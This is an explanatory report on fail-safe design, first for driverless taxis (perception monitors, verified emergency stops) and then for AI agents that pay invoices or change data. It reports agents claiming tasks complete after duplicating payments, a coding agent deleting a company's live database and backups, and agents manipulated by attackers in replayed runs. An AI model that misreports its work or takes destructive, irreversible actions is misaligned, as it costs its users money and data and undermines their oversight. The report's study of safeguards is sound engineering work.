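Engineers can check whether the learned software is likely to be right, instead of checking the actions it outputs. One way is to measure how much a scene differs from the training examples.

The software's own confidence score is the most obvious signal of failure, but a poor one. A program trained to sort objects into ten categories usually has to divide its confidence among those ten, so it can give one of them a high score even when the object belongs to none. Another method is to train several programs and compare their answers, since disagreement suggests an unfamiliar scene. But if they were all trained on the same pictures, they may all make the same mistake. Bansal and colleagues note that such estimates can flag doubtful output but cannot guarantee safety.

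Newer detectors use data from inside the learned software. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for software that finds objects in lidar data. The monitor reads the software's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates before giving an answer, and uses them to predict that the software is about to miss something. It tracks the activations over several successive measurements because perception often gets worse gradually, for example as a parked van hides more of a pedestrian. The monitored software does not need to be retrained. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the monitor distinguished failures better than an otherwise matching version that used one measurement at a time.

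Such a monitor can miss errors or intervene unnecessarily. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates one that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The evaluation penalises missed errors, which make the vehicle less safe, and treats unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability. It also takes into account that some errors are more hazardous than others. Overlooking a pedestrian in the lane could be fatal, while overlooking one on a distant pavement may not matter.

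Catching more failures usually means more false alarms, so *TRIM* reports the false-alarm rate at a range of detection rates. Even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can be unusable when failures are rare.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the taxi assesses the scene once a second and overlooks somebody in its path once in 100 hours. The detector catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary assessments. The detector would produce 36 false alarms an hour, or about 3,800 for every real failure it catches, and would still miss a failure every 2,000 hours. To cause only one false stop per 1,000 hours, the rate assumed in the earlier risk calculation, it would have to raise no more than one false alarm in 3.6 million assessments.

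A strange shadow that causes one false alarm is likely to cause the next two as well, so waiting for three alarms in a row prevents far fewer false stops than it would if false alarms were independent. If they were, the taxi would make a false stop only about once in 280 hours. Waiting also delays the stop, and at 15 m/s the taxi travels 30 metres between the first alarm and the third.

More practically, the taxi could slow down a little at the first alarm and stop only if other evidence supports the alarm. A false alarm would then delay the taxi by a few seconds, and if the alarm is real, a slower taxi needs less room to stop.

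A detector of unfamiliar input would miss the failure in the running example. When the front sensor repeats its last good measurement, the picture of an empty lane looks familiar because the training data contained thousands like it. The detector's measured error rates also hold only if the street resembles the data engineers used to measure them. In a city full of cycle rickshaws, a detector tuned elsewhere might constantly raise false alarms or miss kinds of failure that were absent from the data used to tune it.

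### Planning that always includes a stop

*Fail-safe motion planning* removes the need to detect wrong predictions. Before the taxi starts any movement, its software must find a way to stop after that movement and verify that the stop avoids every place other road users could reach. If the software cannot find a new verified stop in time, the taxi carries out the last verified one.

The taxi always has a safe way to finish because it begins at a standstill, which is safe in a suitable place, and every movement it follows ends in a verified stop. In each planning cycle, it either receives a new movement or continues with the old one. Like a train with the automatic railway brake, it stops unless it is continually cleared to keep going. If the planner crashes, the taxi therefore stops as it would for a blocked road, provided the equipment that follows the stored path still works.

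The rule limits the taxi's speed to what it can see. Its stopping distance is

s = vδ + v²/2a

This adds the distance the taxi covers during δ, the delay before its brakes take hold, to the braking distance from the earlier examples. The stop is already planned, so the delay includes no time for diagnosing a failure or choosing a response. Suppose the taxi has fast brakes with a delay of 0.2 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s, it travels 3 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 21.75 metres to stop.

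If a bend or a parked lorry limits the taxi's view to 20 metres, it cannot count on stopping within that distance from 15 m/s. Setting s to 20 and solving for v gives a limit of about 14.3 m/s. The taxi has to slow down before its view shortens, even if nobody is there.

| Clear road in view | Highest speed, dry (6 m/s²) | Highest speed, wet (4 m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 9.8 m/s | 8.2 m/s |
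| 20 m | 14.3 m/s | 11.9 m/s |
| 40 m | 20.7 m/s | 17.1 m/s |

These limits are for a stationary obstacle just beyond the taxi's view. On a narrow street, a similar car might be coming the other way. If each car must stop within half of the 20 metres, the limit drops to 9.8 m/s.

Magdici and Althoff tested an early version in simulation, using car movements recorded by cameras on a Los Angeles motorway in 2005. Their simulated car started 37 metres behind a slower car, travelling at 20 m/s while the slower car travelled at 13.5 m/s. It planned its path around the slower car's most likely movements, but after 4.5 seconds the slower car moved unexpectedly to the left and the two collided. When the simulated car always kept a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve, it avoided the crash.

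In that test, the planner accounted for everything the other car could do over the next second, but stopping from 20 m/s takes two seconds even at 10 m/s², the hardest braking the simulation allowed. Pek and Althoff (2021) closed this gap in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* by requiring each emergency path to end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. They also delayed the emergency path until the last moment when a safe escape still existed, so that the system would interfere as little as possible.

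The method was tested in 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, the car was given a bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated towards a foam dummy of a car without reacting to it, and the verified path stopped the BMW just in front of the dummy. In others, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian and around a car that existed only in its software. It stayed safe in every experiment, and in the three described in detail, each verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. The scenes were staged and the traffic was simple, so the experiments are better evidence that the car can follow such paths than of how often it would need to.

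To find out how often, Pek and Althoff recorded four ordinary drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and would have intervened in 101 of them. They examined each one:

| Reason for the intervention | Number | Their verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
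| The software's picture of the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| The software did not know who had right of way | 33 | unjustified |
| The software failed to find a safe path that existed | 14 | unjustified |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | unjustified |

The unjustified interventions amounted to just under 1% of checks, close to the hypothetical false-alarm rate that made the unfamiliar-input detector unusable, but they were much less disruptive. The software checked more than four times a second, so one situation could count several times, and all seven map errors came from a single vehicle. The car could also abandon an emergency path as soon as it found a new verified one. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

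The verdicts are somewhat generous, since an uncertain picture does not prove there was danger. Without those 18 cases, only 29 of the 101 interventions responded to an identifiable hazard. Pek and Althoff also do not report how many dangerous situations passed the check, so the study measures false alarms but not missed dangers.

Later work has applied the same rule to other planners. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model suggests driving actions, and the software goes through them until it finds one it can verify. On a motorway, the safe state can be following the vehicle ahead, under a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct, instead of stopping in a fast lane.

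The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) accounts for limited sensor range and areas hidden by other objects. When a movement fails verification, the planner gradually adjusts the acceleration towards that of the emergency path until it finds a movement that passes. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the vehicle may follow a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever other road users could have moved by then.

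All these guarantees depend on what the planner assumes other road users can do. Pek and Althoff's software considers every movement that is physically possible and legal, and adjusts when somebody has visibly broken a rule. If a collision happens anyway, they argue, the manufacturer can show that another road user broke the law. That may settle who is to blame, but it does not protect the person hit. Their test settings also capped pedestrian speed at 2 m/s, and a running child can go faster. The planner assumes that vehicles behind it in its own lane keep a safe distance, so it does not protect a motorcyclist who follows too closely.

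Road conditions can also break the guarantee. Suppose the taxi approaches the 20-metre view at 14.3 m/s, a speed chosen for a dry road, but the road is wet. Its stopping distance is then almost 29 metres, and it would hit a stationary obstacle at the edge of its view at about 8 m/s.

The method also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The taxi's broken front sensor violates this assumption. While it keeps sending its old picture of an empty lane, the planner keeps verifying stops in a space where a pedestrian may be standing. Numbering the measurements solves this problem if the planner treats road as clear only while the measurement of it is fresh. When the numbers stop rising, the planner can no longer verify a new stop, and the taxi carries out the last verified stop. If learned software overlooks a pedestrian, however, the numbers keep rising.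 To catch that failure, the planner needs a separate source of obstacle detections, such as the geometric lidar detector in Perception Simplex.

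## Software agents: stopping, undoing and refusing

A car can use a planner that never moves without a verified stop, because a car standing in a suitable place is safe. An *AI agent*, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, has no obvious equivalent of standing still. It may send messages, change files or pay bills without human validation, and its mistakes persist after it stops running. Designers have three possible safe responses: the agent can stop, it can undo what it has done, or the software around it can refuse any action that nobody has permitted.

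Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices through its bank. The agent pays them one at a time and waits for the bank to confirm each payment before starting the next. After 23 confirmed payments, it sends the 24th, then the connection drops and the agent halts. Nobody can get hurt here, so "harm" has to include lost money and lost data.

### Stopping

Halting limits the damage if the agent has been misreading the invoices, because 16 more payments stay unsent and somebody has time to investigate.

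But Kopetz's rule that the safe state belongs to the controlled object applies here too, and the controlled object is the company's money and records. Switching off the agent does not recall a payment that the bank is already processing. If the agent was going to update the accounts after the last payment, they still show 40 unpaid invoices. Anyone who trusts those accounts, including a restarted copy of the agent, will pay 23 suppliers twice. The 16 unpaid suppliers may start charging late fees or withholding deliveries, so the halt does more harm the longer it lasts.

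Stopping an agent is safe only if its designers have prepared for it. For example, an agent making 40 payments can record each one before sending it and again when the bank confirms it. If the agent is stopped partway, the record might show 23 payments made, 16 not started and one with an unknown outcome, and a named person can take over from there. The stop mechanism must also work without the agent's cooperation.

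Half-done work is hard to repair, even for agents that can do the task itself. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents partway through four tasks on simulated services, such as changing the structure of a database. It counted only runs where the same agent could complete the task without interruption. Trying again led to recovery in none of 310 such runs. Checking the state of the service before trying again led to recovery in 26%, all in one task, where the agent could see the half-finished work and had a way to complete it. In another task, the interruption left behind a lock file that blocked every further attempt. Four tasks are too few to establish a general success rate, but the failures show that an agent needs to be able to see the half-done state and have an action that repairs it.

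### The payment nobody confirmed

The agent cannot tell what happened to payment 24. The bank may never have received the request, it may have paid and lost the reply, or the request may be stuck somewhere and take effect later. The agent sees the same silence in all three cases, and its options have different results:

| What the agent does | The bank never got the request | The bank paid but the reply was lost | The bank pays later |
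| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the payment | supplier unpaid | correct | correct |
| Sends it again | correct | paid twice | paid twice |
| Checks, then sends it again if it is missing | correct | correct | possibly paid twice |
| Sends it again with the same unique key | correct | correct | correct |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the bank's records before resending a payment request cannot always work. Suppose the bank never received the request. An agent that must finish the job has to send it again eventually, say after ten minutes. Now suppose the request is delayed by 15 minutes instead. The bank's records look the same for the first ten minutes, so the agent sends the request again then too, and the supplier gets paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

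The *idempotency key* in the last row is a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The bank carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can keep sending the request until it gets a reply. This works only if the bank supports these keys and the agent attached the key to its first attempt.

The key has to identify the invoice, because a new key for each attempt would not prevent a duplicate payment. A key made from only the supplier's name and the amount would make two genuine £500 invoices from one supplier look like the same payment, and the second would go unpaid. Some services discard keys after a day or so, so an agent that resumes after a long weekend could pay an invoice twice.

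Li measured what agents do when a service's reply is missing, using nine language models and six simulated services over 25,930 runs. A hidden ledger recorded what each service had done. When the service had acted and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. Making agents wait two minutes before checking almost eliminated duplicates when the delay was always 90 seconds, but when delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

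Offering keys on every service cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Sah and colleagues found a similar effect with two commercial models on 12 tasks. After a lost reply, agents recovered in 33% of runs when only some services supported keys and in 97% when all did. Both experiments used simulated services, so they are stronger evidence that keys work than of how often real agents pay twice.

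Agents are also poor at detecting these failures. Li found that they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. The company would therefore need to check the bank statement against the invoices itself, or have separate software do it.

Li found that the strongest models duplicated fewer actions on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on services that did (28% or more), because without a check they usually gave up and asked a person. The invoice agent could likewise leave payment 24 alone and report it. That would be fail-safe behaviour, whereas sending the payment again with a key is fault tolerance, because it completes the task.

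### Undoing

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people review an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. It argues that a person can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. Because the agent acts before anyone has checked its work, the paper adds a way to undo actions and, for those that can't be undone, *damage confinement*, a limit on what the agent can affect.

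Patil and colleagues' software can undo database changes in two ways. It can hold the changes as provisional until the user accepts them, which is reliable but may keep other users waiting. Or it can have the language model write a command that reverses the change, then test both commands on a small copy of the database, though this doesn't guarantee that the reversal will work. For requests to outside services, Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get the reversal wrong once, after which the software records whether it worked. One failed reversal is tolerable for a chat message, but much less so for a large payment. Developers who need certainty can supply their own list of reversible actions.

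This design confines damage mainly by withholding access. An agent asked to send a chat message gets the password for the chat service but not the bank. This does little for the invoice agent, whose job requires access to the bank. Limits on amounts and recipients would help more. If the 40 invoices come to £20,000, a daily limit of £20,000 caps the day's loss, and a list of approved suppliers means a mistaken payment at least goes to a business the company can ask for a refund.

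The idea of undoing a long task step by step comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a *saga*, a long task divided into steps that each take effect separately. Every step T has a *compensating transaction* C that cancels its effect. If the third step fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

For a holiday, compensation might mean cancelling the hotel and then the flight after failing to hire a car. This does not restore the original state exactly, because other people can see each booking as soon as it takes effect. Another traveller may have been told that the flight was full and booked a different one.

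Sagas suit tasks whose steps are worthless unless all of them succeed. Paying invoices is different because each payment settles a separate debt. Reversing 23 correct payments because the 24th is in doubt would leave 23 debts unpaid again, so the company should resolve payment 24 and carry on.

Several recent systems apply the idea to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares compensating actions while it plans a task, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to reverse. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps in advance so that a person can inspect them before the action takes place. This resembles planning a car's stop before its next movement.

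Whether any of this restores the original situation depends on the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. somebody has a full record of the earlier state;
2. whoever acted can put that state back without another person's help;
3. no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An edit to a private file can meet all three if the agent saved a copy. A payment usually fails the second, because the supplier has to agree to return the money, and it always fails the third. An email to an outsider also fails the third as soon as it arrives, even if nobody has read it. The agent can then only compensate, by requesting a refund or apologizing. Li's benchmark still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was without the money for a while.

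Undoing an agent's action can erase later changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy of a file wiped out changes that somebody else had made after the agent's edit. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also removed a row added later. Merging the two versions of the file worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

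Restoring the agent's own memory is even riskier. If the invoice agent restarts from a copy of its memory saved after the tenth payment, it will treat invoices 11 to 23 as unpaid and may pay them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of such duplication. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers deal with rollback, and none measured how well recovery worked. The experiments by Li and by Sah and colleagues, published a few months later, begin to fill that gap.

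### Refusing by default

The third candidate is refusal, which happens before anything has gone wrong. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed *fail-safe defaults* among eight principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, a system should refuse every request unless a rule permits it.

They argue that refusing by default makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. The track circuit exposed broken wires in the same way. Suppose the invoice agent may pay only the suppliers on a list, and somebody forgets to add one. The bank software refuses the payment, the supplier complains and the company corrects the list. If the company instead lists the accounts that the agent must not pay, and leaves out a fraudster's, the payment goes through and may go unnoticed.

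A locksmith would call refusing unapproved actions fail-secure, since the door stays shut. Unlike a train's brake, this kind of refusal does not respond to a breakdown. If an agent misreads £100 as £1,000 and pays an approved supplier, it breaks no rule unless the company also limits payment amounts.

Waghmare and Sufi apply the same default to undoing. They grade agents' actions on a five-level scale, from read-only to irreversible, and treat any unrecognised action as irreversible. An agent needs approval for any action above the second level. Of the 536 tools they graded, 333 only read information and 115 were irreversible.

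The grades are uncertain. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools using an AI system's suggestions. His ratings matched the original grades for only 75 of them, and he rated most of the others higher.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs to see when a guard based on these grades would have requested approval. In all 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and the harmful action could be identified, the guard would have requested approval before that action. A simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would have triggered a request in 18. The entire difference came from the guard treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of private data.

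However, the guard did not reduce the number of interruptions. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times for the simpler rule. These requests are the software agent's false stops. A person who sees many of them may begin to approve them without reading or widen the agent's permissions to avoid them. A replay cannot show how often that would happen, because nobody was there to answer the requests.

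A refusal partway through a task also leaves it half done, as described earlier. If invoice 24 exceeds the spending limit, the agent stops with 23 suppliers paid. The company can avoid this by checking all 40 invoices against the limits before paying the first. Patil and colleagues suggest that more services should offer a *dry run*, which previews the result of a request without carrying it out.

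### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent damaged live data at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the company's service was down for 30 hours. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task, but most of the published detail comes from Crane.

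Nothing stopped the agent in time. The deletion was a single action that took nine seconds, so a stop button would have helped only someone already watching and ready to press it. PocketOS could not undo the deletion because the backups were deleted along with the database. Refusal by default might have prevented the deletion, but Railway's system accepted the request.

Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. It later restored the data "apparently in full", Tom's Hardware reported. By Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, the action was still not reversible, because recovery depended on the provider's staff, which an agent's designer could not have counted on.

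Railway also widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. A delay gives people time to cancel an otherwise irreversible action. Nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance, but somebody still has to notice it within the 48 hours. The invoice agent's payments could also wait, perhaps for an hour, so that a person could cancel them before the money left the account.

### Guardrails and layers of protection

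Software companies often call their controls on AI systems "guardrails". In the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a longer paper, safety researchers question whether this view is too simple and look to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk. The metaphor does make the controls sound simpler than they are. A road guardrail is a solid barrier along a visible edge, whereas a program that checks an agent's payments has to decide each time whether to allow one, and it can be wrong.

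Safety engineers in industries such as chemicals instead use *layers of protection*, which are several different safeguards, each with a stated job and an estimated chance of failing. For the invoice agent, the layers might be a list of approved suppliers, a spending limit, a unique key on every payment, an hour's delay and a daily comparison with the bank statement. Listing them this way makes gaps easier to find. For example, the key prevents double payments but not wrong amounts, which only the spending limit, the delay or the comparison could catch.

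The layers have to be independent for their protection to add up. At PocketOS, one request could delete both the database and its backups, so they were not independent layers. If the same language model pays the invoices and compares them with the bank statement, it may misread an invoice the same way twice.

### Stopping and fail-safe plans in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

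On a natural reading, the article's words "in a safe state" require the developer to work out what a safe state would be and to make sure that stopping the system puts it in that state. A button that only ended the program would halt the invoice agent but leave one payment in doubt and the accounts showing 40 unpaid invoices. The Act does not define "safe state", so developers have to justify their own answer.

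Under Article 15, a high-risk system's robustness may be achieved through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This wording treats fail-safe plans as a form of redundancy, although redundancy usually keeps a function running and a fail-safe stops it. The two are compatible if the spare equipment is there to complete the stop, as with a driverless car's reserve battery. The word "may" leaves developers free to achieve robustness in other ways.

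These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would normally fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not require its developer to provide a stop that ends in a safe state.
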